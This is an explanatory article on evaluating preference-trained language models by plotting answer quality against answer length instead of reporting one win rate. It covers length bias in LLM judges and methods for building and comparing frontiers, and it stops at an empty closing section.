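# Reporting alignment results as quality-versus-length frontiers instead of single scores

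## Why one alignment score is hard to read when answers differ in length

A quality-versus-length frontier plots the best quality that a method for training language models reaches at each answer length, whereas a conventional report gives one score. It matters most for preference training, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly. Preference training usually makes answers longer, and graders often favour longer answers, so a higher score may reflect better answers, longer ones, or both.

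The public leaderboard AlpacaEval ranks chat models by how often an automatic judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed opponent. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the standings from March 2024, when a version of the open model Snorkel-Mistral scored 34.9% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0%. Snorkel-Mistral's answers were also nearly twice as long. The two percentages show that the judge preferred Snorkel-Mistral's answers more often, but not whether length explains the difference. Snorkel-Mistral might lose its lead if it had to write at Claude's length, or Claude might catch up if asked for more detail. The second is plausible because one GPT-4 model scored 22.9% when the prompt asked for brevity and 64.3% when it asked for detail.

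### How preference training works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the standard three-step alignment recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. A model fresh from its initial training only continues text, so they began with supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the model learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives higher scores to answers that people would probably prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

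The usual way to turn pairwise choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the model puts the probability that a person prefers answer 1 at

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of one unit gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the contractors' actual choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then maximises

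average reward − β × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty is there: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a restraint the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Their paper also introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO pursues the same objective by training the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

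These formulas have no term for length, but length affects the result through the comparisons. If annotators picked the longer answer more often, whatever their reasons, a reward model that scores long answers highly will fit their choices better, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of data. Reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on web questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversation. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gain in simulated preference.

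Preference training often makes answers longer, but not always. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares a dozen preference-training methods. Some of its runs start from a supervised model that averaged 1,254 tokens per answer and scored 9.92% on the ArenaHard test. DPO raised that score to 38.54% and cut the average answer to 921 tokens. CPO, a related method, reached 36.04% with answers averaging 1,588 tokens. The two scores are only 2.5 points apart, although CPO's answers were 667 tokens longer on average.

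### Judges, baselines and win rates

Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on people to measure quality. Their contractors preferred the largest trained model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so developers now mostly use a language model as the judge. It compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, or it grades a single answer.

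AlpacaEval is a convenient example because its design is simple. It has 805 fixed instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into a public demo. The evaluated model and a baseline model each answer every instruction. The baseline is the same for all evaluated models; in the 2024 version that Dubois and colleagues describe, it was GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers in random order and returns the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those 805 probabilities, times 100. It amounts to the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer, with near-ties counting as roughly half a win. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%.

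A win rate therefore depends on the opponent as well as the model being tested. GPT-4 Turbo, the common opponent, gave answers about 20% shorter than Snorkel-Mistral's and about 50% longer than Claude's. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers to cancel any preference for the one shown first, but they did not adjust for length because people showed similar preferences in the data they examined. Once the test became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preferences much further than they could exploit people's.

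### Why a longer answer may win

Length bias is a judge's or reward model's preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. A longer answer may win because it contains more information, because extra headings and elaboration make it look more thorough without adding information, or because the judge simply favours length. Only the first reason justifies the win, but a leaderboard score doesn't distinguish between the three.

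Judges prefer longer answers partly because of their content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write concise, ordinary and detailed versions of the same answers, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the more detailed versions. When they repeated an answer's text three times, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did worse than the originals. So this judge did not reward every kind of added length, although repetition is such an obvious fault that it could have masked a weaker preference for length.

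In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of answers to separate the effects of content and length. In 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. In another 50 pairs, the longer answer was nearly three times the length of the shorter one and elaborated on it without adding facts. The judges differed on these pairs. Soumik scored each judge by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers at −0.12.

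Those expansions cannot distinguish a judge that favours length from one that favours answers that look thorough. There is some evidence that appearance affects judges' choices. Given identical content with and without formatting, four of Soumik's five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, against 57% for two human annotators. But no test of length bias isolates length completely. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that rewriting an answer to make it longer can also change its fluency or style, and that two independently written answers of different lengths may differ in quality.

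Judges' preference for longer answers can also be compared with people's. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people was negligible when the two answers were close in length, but grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. If the human rate roughly reflects how often the longer answer has better content, the judges' bias is modest on average and concentrated where lengths differ most, which is where a single score most needs to be reliable. But people also favor longer answers, so the human rate is a lenient standard.

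Small differences in length can accompany large differences in outcome. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, though winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. When the team held every summary to a fixed length budget, the figure dropped to 57%. The longer summaries may have carried more facts, so the drop may not all be due to bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better for the same question and judge, and the same caution applies there.

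Newer judges may be less biased toward longer answers, at least where one answer is clearly right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT-6 on 1,135 pairs of unequal length from RewardBench, a collection in which every pair has a known better answer. The better answer was the longer one 49.9% of the time, and GPT-6 picked the longer one 49.4% of the time. A length bias could still appear on open-ended requests, where a judge has less basis for choosing.

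Some reward models now favor concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model identified the correct solution to school mathematics problems 83.7% of the time when that solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a newer model, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%. A developer therefore cannot assume that every grader overrates long answers by the same amount.

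Even if a judge had no length bias, a single win rate would leave out something users care about. Longer answers take more time to read and cost more to generate, and a reader who wants a quick reply may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker answer at half the length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer may be more informative. Whether the extra information is worth the extra length depends on the user, who can't make that choice from a score that combines the two.

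### Operating points, dominance and the frontier

The remedy is to report length and quality separately. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, while preparing a model for use inside the company T-Tech. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B in several ways and recorded each version's win rate and mean answer length on Ru-Arena-Hard, a Russian-language test. GRPO, in the table below, is a form of reinforcement learning.

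| Training | Mean length (tokens) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,388 | 74.92 |
| DPO | 2,064 | 85.13 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 1,274 | 82.66 |
| GRPO with a length penalty and a stronger drift penalty | 1,220 | 86.02 |

Each row is an operating point, which is the mean length and quality measured for one setting or one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). An operating point (L₁, Q₁) dominates another, (L₂, Q₂), when it is at least as short (L₁ ≤ L₂) and at least as good (Q₁ ≥ Q₂), and either strictly shorter or strictly better. A method's frontier is the set of its operating points that none of its other points dominate.

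Among the first three rows, GRPO with a length penalty dominates supervised fine-tuning because its answers are shorter and win more often. Neither length-penalised GRPO nor DPO dominates the other, because DPO's win rate is 2.47 points higher but its answers are 790 tokens longer. The frontier of these three methods therefore consists of DPO and length-penalised GRPO. A report of win rates alone would rank DPO first and omit that its answers are 62% longer.

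Going from length-penalised GRPO to DPO moves along the frontier, since quality and length both increase. An upward shift is higher quality at the same length. In the last row, GRPO with a stronger penalty on drift gained 3.36 points over the version with the length penalty alone, and its answers were 54 tokens shorter. This is an upward shift large enough that the new point dominates the other three. Its win rate is only 0.89 points above DPO's, a lead that another training run might erase, but chance is unlikely to explain why its answers are 41% shorter.

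On prompts from T-Tech's own staff and applications, Tsymboi and colleagues report that the stronger drift penalty shortened answers from 362 to 320 tokens and lowered the win rate from 59.09% to 58.31%. Neither version dominates the other on those prompts. The same change was an upward shift on the public test but a movement along the frontier in the setting the model was meant for, so a frontier depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the method.

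Comparing models at equal length also removes much of the length bias, since neither model can gain from giving longer answers. It doesn't remove a judge's bias toward formatting, because two models can use different amounts of formatting in the same number of tokens.

Reporting results as quality-versus-length frontiers raises questions that don't arise with a single score. Developers have to decide what units to measure length in and how to get answers of several lengths from one method, and readers have to decide what to conclude when two frontiers cross. Scores are noisy, so a frontier made of the best points from many checkpoints may be higher partly by luck. It is also unclear in advance whether preference training mostly raises the frontier or mostly moves models along it. Statistical corrections and explicit length penalties can reduce the results to one number again, but they may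 rank methods differently from the frontiers they replace. For models that reason at length before they answer, it may be better to compare quality with total computation, because the visible answer can be a small part of that computation.

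## Choosing the axes and producing results at different lengths

To draw a frontier, a developer has to choose how to measure quality and length, then get answers of several lengths from the same model or training method. Each choice affects what the frontier means.

### Measuring quality

Win rates are the usual choice for open-ended prompts. A close relative is the net win score in *ODIN* (2024), a study of how reinforcement learning lengthens answers. GPT-4 compares the trained model's answers with those of the model before training, and

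win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

If a model wins on 120 of 300 prompts, loses on 90 and ties on 90, its win score is 60. Its win rate, counting each tie as half a win, is 55%. An even match gives 50 on both scales, but the win score is twice as far from 50 otherwise, so a 10-point gap on a win-score plot can equal a 5-point gap on a win-rate plot.

A rubric scores each answer, for instance from 1 to 10, without comparing it to another answer. The rubric should not deduct marks for wordiness, because length would then affect both axes.

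Accuracy is a good quality measure for tasks with right or wrong answers because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026) reports that limiting tokens cut some models' accuracy by up to 36%, while raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models from low to high did not improve accuracy. A plot of accuracy against tokens would show both results. But accuracy doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear or complete, which matters for most chat prompts.

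When the scores come from a judge or a reward model, the frontier shows the best judged quality at each length. Suppose a judge adds 3 points for every 100 tokens. One version of a model has a true quality of 60 at 200 tokens, and another has 59 at 300. The judge scores them 66 and 68, so the longer version appears on the frontier even though the shorter one dominates it in true quality and length. If another method also writes 300 tokens, the judge adds the same 9 points, so the gap between the methods at that length is still correct. This kind of length bias therefore distorts the slope of a frontier more than the vertical distance between two frontiers.

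Reward models can also favour concise answers, as some in *One Bias After Another* do. A frontier scored with one of these would probably show long answers as worse than they are.

Comparing answers at equal length does not remove the judges' preference for formatting, which may be a larger problem than their preference about length. Four of Soumik's five judges had a stronger preference for formatting than any preference about length. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step reduced the formatting preference by only about a quarter. Soumik recommends putting all answers into a common format before judging them.

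### Measuring length

Token counts are convenient for comparing versions of one model, and they track the cost of generating text. They are less reliable across model families, because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *ArmBench-LLM 1.0*, a benchmark for Armenian, reports that some tokenizers need significantly fewer tokens than others for the same text. Comparisons across families should measure length in characters, words, or tokens from a single tokenizer applied to every answer.

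Models that reason before answering write text that users may never see. The length axis should count only the final answer if it represents reading time, but should also include the hidden reasoning if it represents cost.

The choice of average matters as well. Suppose a test has 75 easy prompts and 25 hard ones. Model A writes 300 tokens every time. Model B writes 100 tokens on each easy prompt and 900 on each hard one, so its mean is

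(75 × 100 + 25 × 900) / 100 = 300 tokens.

The two models have the same position on a mean-length axis, but B's median is 100 tokens and A's is 300. B gives short answers when they are enough and long ones when the prompt is hard, while A gives medium-length answers to every prompt. Length bias can also still affect the comparison despite the equal means. A's answer is longer on 75 of the 100 prompts, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would give A a 75% win rate. Grouping prompts by difficulty and reporting length and quality for each group would show the difference.

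The mean is the right average for measuring total output, since multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the total number of tokens. The median describes a typical answer and changes little when a few answers are very long. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin et al., 2026) studied ordinary text prompts that provoke excessive output and found that a fixed reminder to be concise mainly shortened the longest answers. Such a reminder can lower the mean a good deal while barely changing the median. The paper also reports how often answers reach 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, a useful addition to either average.

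Average length depends on the prompts. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 591 tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 1,436 on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. A mean over both tests would change with the share of questions from each, even if the model stayed the same.

### Excess length over a sufficient answer

Raw length doesn't account for how much a prompt requires. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, which measures how much longer an answer is than the shortest one that would suffice. It has 304 prompts in three categories: 60 unclear messages such as "help", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. The team wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", and for an unclear message it is usually a short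 request for clarification.

If L is the length in characters of the model's visible answer to a prompt, and B is the length of the sufficient answer, then

YapScore = max(0, L − B).

The command that counts the lines in a file takes 14 characters. A model that wraps it in a 173-character explanation has a YapScore of 159. Borisov and colleagues take the median score in each category and average the three medians:

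YapIndex = (median for unclear messages + median for facts + median for code) / 3.

The medians keep a few runaway answers from dominating the result, and the equal weights keep the larger categories from counting for more.

Among 76 models available around the end of 2025, the index ran from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, though the correlation with release date was only 0.21. Models with similar indices could behave quite differently:

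| Model | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 85.3 | 61.5 | 41 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-5.2 wrote much more in reply to unclear messages, and GPT-5.1-Codex added more text around code. The index doesn't show these differences, just as mean length doesn't show the difference between models A and B.

Reasoning before the answer did not consistently lengthen or shorten the visible text. Turning it on lowered DeepSeek V3.2's index from 426 to 215, raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800 and left Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged. Visible length is therefore a poor guide to how much a model writes in total.

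YapBench doesn't measure quality. An answer too short to be useful gets a perfect score of 0, and the team didn't check correctness because the prompts are so easy. Excess length can replace raw length on the horizontal axis, but the vertical axis still needs a quality score. Measuring excess length also requires prompts with an agreed shortest answer, which excludes most requests for advice, analysis or creative writing. *AMoPO* (2025), a paper on training for several objectives, has a verbosity scale for such cases. It grades length relative to what the prompt asked for, from 0 to 4, with 2 for an answer of about adequate length. The length axis then depends on a grader's opinion.

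### Producing answers at several lengths

Evaluating one model once gives a single operating point. Developers have several ways to get more, and the resulting frontiers answer different questions.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the points show |
|---|---|---|
| A request for brevity or a word limit | The trained model | How well one model writes at different lengths when asked |
| A training setting | The starting model, data and algorithm | What a training method can produce with tuning |
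| The checkpoint | The configuration | What one run passes through during training |
| The mix of separately trained updates | The updates themselves | Which trade-offs are available without further training |

Prompting is the easiest way to vary length, and users can do it themselves. A general request for brevity doesn't specify a length, while a word limit lets the developer aim for particular points, such as 50, 100 and 200 words. Models follow such limits only loosely unless they have been trained to follow them. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to answer 330 questions completely in about 200 words each. The instruction cut Qwen2.5-3B's output by 68.4% but Mistral-7B's by only 17.5%. A frontier should therefore plot the actual output length, not the requested length.

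A fixed word limit can lengthen answers. On one mathematics question, Mistral-7B's answer grew from 183 to 260 tokens under MinimalLM, which combines the 200-word instruction with a mechanism for ending long answers early. The mechanism can only shorten an answer, so the instruction must have caused the increase. A single word limit also pushes a model towards medium-length answers on all prompts, which may remove the variation in length between easy and hard prompts that made model B useful.

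Across the three models, the instruction alone reduced tokens by 45.3% and lowered the average grade from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10. MinimalLM saved 47.6% of tokens and scored 8.04, while the original answers cut to the same overall length scored only 6.46, or 6.82 after the team trimmed them back to a complete sentence. A frontier built by truncation would therefore understate what the model can do, because truncation keeps the opening of a long answer, while an instruction lets the model plan a short one. The wording of the instruction matters too. Alyosify and colleagues told the models to put the most important information first and avoid repetition, which could improve an answer at any length.

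Prompting holds the model fixed, so it can't show what a training method could produce with other settings. *ODIN* trained many versions of Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, with different learning rates, drift penalties and caps on the reward, and plotted each version's win score against its mean length in tokens. A stronger drift penalty limited the growth in length but also kept the win score closer to the starting model's. Each setting needs its own training run, and a method that gets more runs has more chances to produce a good point. *ODIN* searched more settings for the standard methods than for its own, so extra searching can't explain an advantage for its method.

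Evaluating several checkpoints from each run adds points without adding runs. *ODIN* evaluated up to three per run: the one at step 500, the one at the final step, 702, and the one with the highest reward on held-out prompts. If answers get longer during training, the checkpoints will cover several lengths, but they will also differ in how much training they have had. An early checkpoint may score poorly because the model has learned little, and the final model might do better at the same length if asked to be brief.

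Developers can also train for two objectives separately and mix the results. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, did this with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, using 6,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and 6,000 for verbosity, where less verbosity counts as better. Each run produces an update, τ, which is a list of changes to the model's original parameters, θ₀. The mixed model is

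θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ_help + λ₂τ_verb.

Changing λ₁ or λ₂ gives a new model, and possibly a new operating point, without more training. Running DPO on the two datasets combined gives only one point per run.

Adding updates in this way works only if they don't interfere with each other. Erdogan's tangent-space method therefore trains a linear approximation of the model,

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δθ,

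where f is the model's output for prompt x, Δθ is the change in parameters and J records how strongly each parameter affects the output. In a linear model, the effects of two updates simply add up. Erdogan compared this method with mixing ordinary DPO updates, keeping λ₁ at 1 and raising λ₂ from 0 to 5. A reward model scored the answers to 100 prompts for helpfulness (higher is better) and verbosity (lower is better).

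| λ₂ | Ordinary DPO: helpfulness | Ordinary DPO: verbosity | Tangent-space: helpfulness | Tangent-space: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.30 | 49.54 | 51.83 | 55.11 |
| 1 | 50.87 | 50.07 | 56.59 | 59.67 |
| 2 | 39.21 | 24.39 | 55.77 | 51.74 |
| 3 | 33.32 | 12.00 | 51.66 | 37.12 |
| 4.5 | 32.89 | 10.01 | 46.56 | 24.28 |

The tangent-space model's scores change gradually at the higher weights, while ordinary DPO loses more than 11 points of helpfulness between λ₂ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. At a verbosity of about 24, the tangent-space model scores 7.35 points higher on helpfulness than ordinary DPO.

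The tangent-space method's advantage is less certain than it looks, because scores for the same settings vary widely between Erdogan's sweeps. The model with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 appears in three of them, and with ordinary DPO its helpfulness is 51.30, 50.54 and 31.50. These scores should nearly agree, since the settings are the same and the model always chose the most probable next token. Instead they differ by almost 20 points, which is more than the advantage itself. The results show how mixing can trace out a frontier, but they are weak evidence that the tangent-space method gives a better one. Verbosity is also scored by a reward model rather than measured in tokens, so that axis carries whatever biases the reward model has.

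### Giving raters a length budget

Another approach changes the instructions given to raters and leaves the answers unchanged. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. They worried that if raters preferred longer summaries, the models would learn to write the longest ones allowed, so they asked raters to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, raters were to imagine that each writer had been allotted exactly that many tokens, and to pick the summary that made better use of them.

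The team also gave the writers of the example summaries varied target lengths, mostly between 100 and 200 tokens, so that the models would learn to produce summaries of different lengths. Wu and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on quality under these rules and made no further correction. But they had capped summaries at 128 tokens for passages and 384 for the highest levels, so raters rarely had to compare texts of very different lengths. Raters would probably find it harder to imagine a fair budget when one answer is five times as long as the other.

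Budget-adjusted ratings also differ from ordinary quality scores because they measure how well a summary uses its token budget. A 100-token summary and a 200-token summary that use their budgets equally well should get the same rating, even if the longer one is much more informative. These ratings, plotted against length, show where a model writes efficiently, but they don't show whether the second hundred tokens are worth having.

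## Building a frontier and comparing two of them

After measuring several operating points, a developer can find the frontier by sorting them and going through the sorted list once. Comparing two frontiers is harder, because each method may be better at some lengths, and any single-number summary of the difference gives some lengths more weight than others.

### Finding the frontier

The procedure has three steps:

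1. Sort the operating points from shortest to longest. If two have the same length, put the better one first.
2. Keep the first point, and record its quality as the best so far.
3. Go through the other points in order. If a point's quality is higher than the best so far, keep it and update the record. Otherwise discard it.

This works because a point can only be dominated by one that is at least as short, and the sort puts all of those earlier in the list. Comparing each point's quality with the best so far is therefore enough.

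This example compares two invented training methods, A and B, with five checkpoints each. Length is the mean number of tokens per answer, and quality is the win rate in per cent.

| A: length | A: win rate | Kept? | B: length | B: win rate | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | yes | 190 | 50 | yes |
| 240 | 52 | yes | 230 | 55 | yes |
| 280 | 51 | no | 260 | 54 | no |
| 300 | 57 | yes | 270 | 58 | yes |
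| 360 | 60 | yes | 320 | 59 | yes |

A's 280-token checkpoint goes because A had already reached 52% with 240 tokens. B's 260-token checkpoint goes for the same reason. Each method keeps four points. (The example treats the win rates as exact, although in practice a one-point difference could easily be noise.)

B has the better checkpoint for any limit on mean length below 360 tokens. A leaderboard that took each method's best checkpoint would still rank A first, because A's best score is 60% and B's is 59%.

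Points are sorted by length, regardless of training order. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) plots checkpoints from different training steps by accuracy and tool-use efficiency to show how the trade-off changes during training. Such a plot can include checkpoints dominated by others from the same run. These are useful for understanding the run, but nobody would choose to deploy them.

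### Filling the gaps between checkpoints

A frontier is a handful of points, and a reader may want to know what a method offers at a length between two of them. The most cautious answer is a staircase. For a length limit L, it gives the best quality among the checkpoints that fit:

f(L) = the highest Qᵢ among checkpoints with Lᵢ ≤ L.

A's staircase stays at 52% from 240 tokens up to 300, where it jumps to 57%. Because it includes only tested checkpoints, it probably understates what the method could do at 290 tokens.

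Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a higher estimate. At 270 tokens, A's line is at 54.5%, halfway between 52% and 57%. This looks like a guess about an untested checkpoint, but a developer can reach the line, on average, with the two existing ones. For each prompt, use the longer checkpoint with probability p and the shorter one otherwise. Then

expected length = (1 − p) × L₁ + p × L₂,

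expected quality = (1 − p) × Q₁ + p × Q₂.

With p = ½, A's 240-token and 300-token checkpoints average 270 tokens and 54.5%. Other values of p give the other points on the line. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument for systems that send each prompt to one of several language models, with cost in place of length.

The argument holds only if both axes are averages over prompts, as mean length and win rate are. It fails for median length. Suppose one checkpoint always writes 240 tokens and another always writes 300, and a developer uses the second for a quarter of prompts. The mean is 255 tokens, a quarter of the way from 240 to 300, but the median is still 240.

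Since any two checkpoints can be mixed, a checkpoint below the line between two others is redundant on average, even if neither dominates it. Removing all such checkpoints leaves the convex hull, the outer edge of the set, along which each extra token adds no more quality than the one before. In the example, the hull and the straight lines are identical. A gains 0.10 points per token on its first segment, 0.083 on its second and 0.05 on its third, so none of its points lies below a line between two others. The same is true of B.

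Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, have a real case in which the hull removes a point. They tested ways of solving 164 programming problems and recorded accuracy and total cost:

| System | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation: start with a cheap model, switch to a dearer one if the code fails example tests | $0.27 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4, one attempt | $1.93 | 89.6% |
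| Warming: up to five attempts by GPT-4, with more randomness in later ones | $2.45 | 93.2% |

No single system dominates one attempt by GPT-4, which costs $1.93. But using warming for a random 76% of problems and escalation for the rest would cost the same and have a higher expected accuracy, 91.2%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore leave the single attempt off their frontier.

Keeping only the points on the hull can remove most of a frontier. In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) evaluated all 100 ways of assigning ten models to two roles, a planner and a solver, on a question-answering test. Only 6 of the 15 assignments on the frontier of quality against cost were also on the hull. A user who wants one fixed assignment might well prefer one of the other nine.

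A random mixture has drawbacks. The same question may get a brief answer one day and a long one the next. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) makes a similar objection to classifiers that decide at random, because they may treat the same person differently on repeated use. The developer also has to keep two models running. And a mixture can have a good average even if some of its answers are bad. Hu, Bieker and colleagues extend a system's curve to lower costs by mixing it with a system that costs nothing and scores zero. Applied to chat, this would let A average 100 tokens, with an expected win rate of about 24%, by leaving half of all prompts unanswered. That result would appear on the plot even though no user would accept it.

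Random mixing is more useful as a minimum standard. A program that sends difficult prompts to the checkpoint with longer responses and easy ones to the checkpoint with shorter responses should do better than the line, and Hu, Bieker and colleagues consider it worthwhile only if it does. A report for users who will run one checkpoint should show the staircase, or at least clearly mark the measured points on any line.

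### Comparing frontiers at a chosen length or quality

The clearest result is full dominance, when every point on one frontier is dominated by some point on the other. Every user who wants high quality and short answers should then prefer the dominating method, however they weigh the two. Li and Yao (2017) note in *Dominance Move* that in most comparisons neither set of points dominates the other. B comes close to full dominance. It dominates A's checkpoints at 200, 240 and 300 tokens, but the two staircases cross at 360 tokens because none of B's checkpoints reaches the 60% that A scores there.

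Li and Yao propose measuring how far one set of points would have to move to cover the other. B would need to raise its 320-token checkpoint by one percentage point. The smallest change that would work for A is to make its 200-token checkpoint 10 tokens shorter and 11 percentage points better, a total of 21. By this measure, B is much closer to full dominance. But A's total adds tokens to percentage points, so it depends on treating one token as equal to one percentage point.

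A simpler way to compare two frontiers is to fix a length limit and report the difference in quality, or to fix a quality level and report the number of tokens saved. Both numbers come directly from the staircases.

| Length limit | A | B | B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| 240 | 52 | 55 | 3 |
| 280 | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| 300 | 57 | 58 | 1 |
| 320 | 57 | 59 | 2 |
| 360 | 60 | 59 | −1 |

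| Win rate required | Tokens needed by A | Tokens needed by B | Saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 240 | 190 | 50 |
| 55 | 300 | 230 | 70 |
| 58 | 360 | 270 | 90 |
| 59 | 360 | 320 | 40 |
| 60 | 360 | not reached | – |

A developer who must keep answers under 300 tokens on average needs the first table, and one who must reach a certain standard of quality needs the second. At a standard of 58%, B uses a quarter fewer tokens than A. No B checkpoint reaches 60%, so there is no saving to report at that standard.

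B's lead falls from 6 points at 280 tokens to 1 point at 300, mostly because of where A's checkpoints happen to lie. If straight lines connect the checkpoints, the lead is 2.9 points at 280 tokens and 1.6 at 300. The lines also cross sooner, at 340 tokens instead of 360, if B stays at 59% beyond its last checkpoint. A report that gives the gap at only one length should say how it filled in the curves.

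*ODIN* compares the best checkpoints of two methods at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, which are close to the average response lengths of the starting model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model trained with DPO. Using lengths that existing models produce is sensible because it keeps the comparison within a range that people use. On the full plot, *ODIN*'s frontier is above those of the standard reinforcement-learning methods only from 210 tokens up. The paper gives less weight to shorter answers because the starting model averaged 220 tokens and shorter ones may be of lower quality. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a user who wants 180-token answers would have to look at the part of the plot below 210 tokens.

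### Averaging the gap over a range

Video compression engineers have compared curves like these since 2001. An encoder can produce a better picture by using more data per second (the bitrate), so a single quality score is little help in judging which encoder is better. *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (Herglotz, Och and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard summary, the Bjøntegaard delta. Engineers run each encoder at several settings, often four, and fit a smooth curve through its results, with the logarithm of the bitrate on the horizontal axis. They then average the horizontal distance between the two curves over the range of quality that both encoders reach, and convert it to a percentage difference in bitrate.

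The vertical distance gives a second average. *Performance of AV1 Real-Time Mode* (2020) calculates both averages for one pair of encoders. On average, the newer encoder needed 21.68% less data for the same quality and scored 5.81 points higher at the same bitrate.

We can calculate the same averages for A and B from their staircases. Both methods reach win rates from 50% to 59%, and over that range B saves 47 tokens on average. Both have checkpoints between 200 and 320 tokens, and over that range B's win rate is 3.5 points higher on average. Each average is fair for its range, but neither range includes the one place where A is ahead, a win rate of 60%, which A reaches with 360 tokens and B never reaches. Someone who read only the averages would therefore conclude that B is better everywhere.

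Herglotz and colleagues list small overlaps and crossing curves among the method's known problems, and recommend also plotting the difference between the curves. For A and B, that plot would show B leading by 1 to 7 points, then A leading by 1. Herglotz and colleagues also found that fitting a curve to only a few points adds error. This error averaged less than half a percentage point in the standard use but up to 5 points in some others, and using more points roughly halved the larger errors. Answer quality has no such record of well-behaved curves, so a small average advantage calculated from three or four checkpoints per method deserves little confidence.

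### Area under the frontier

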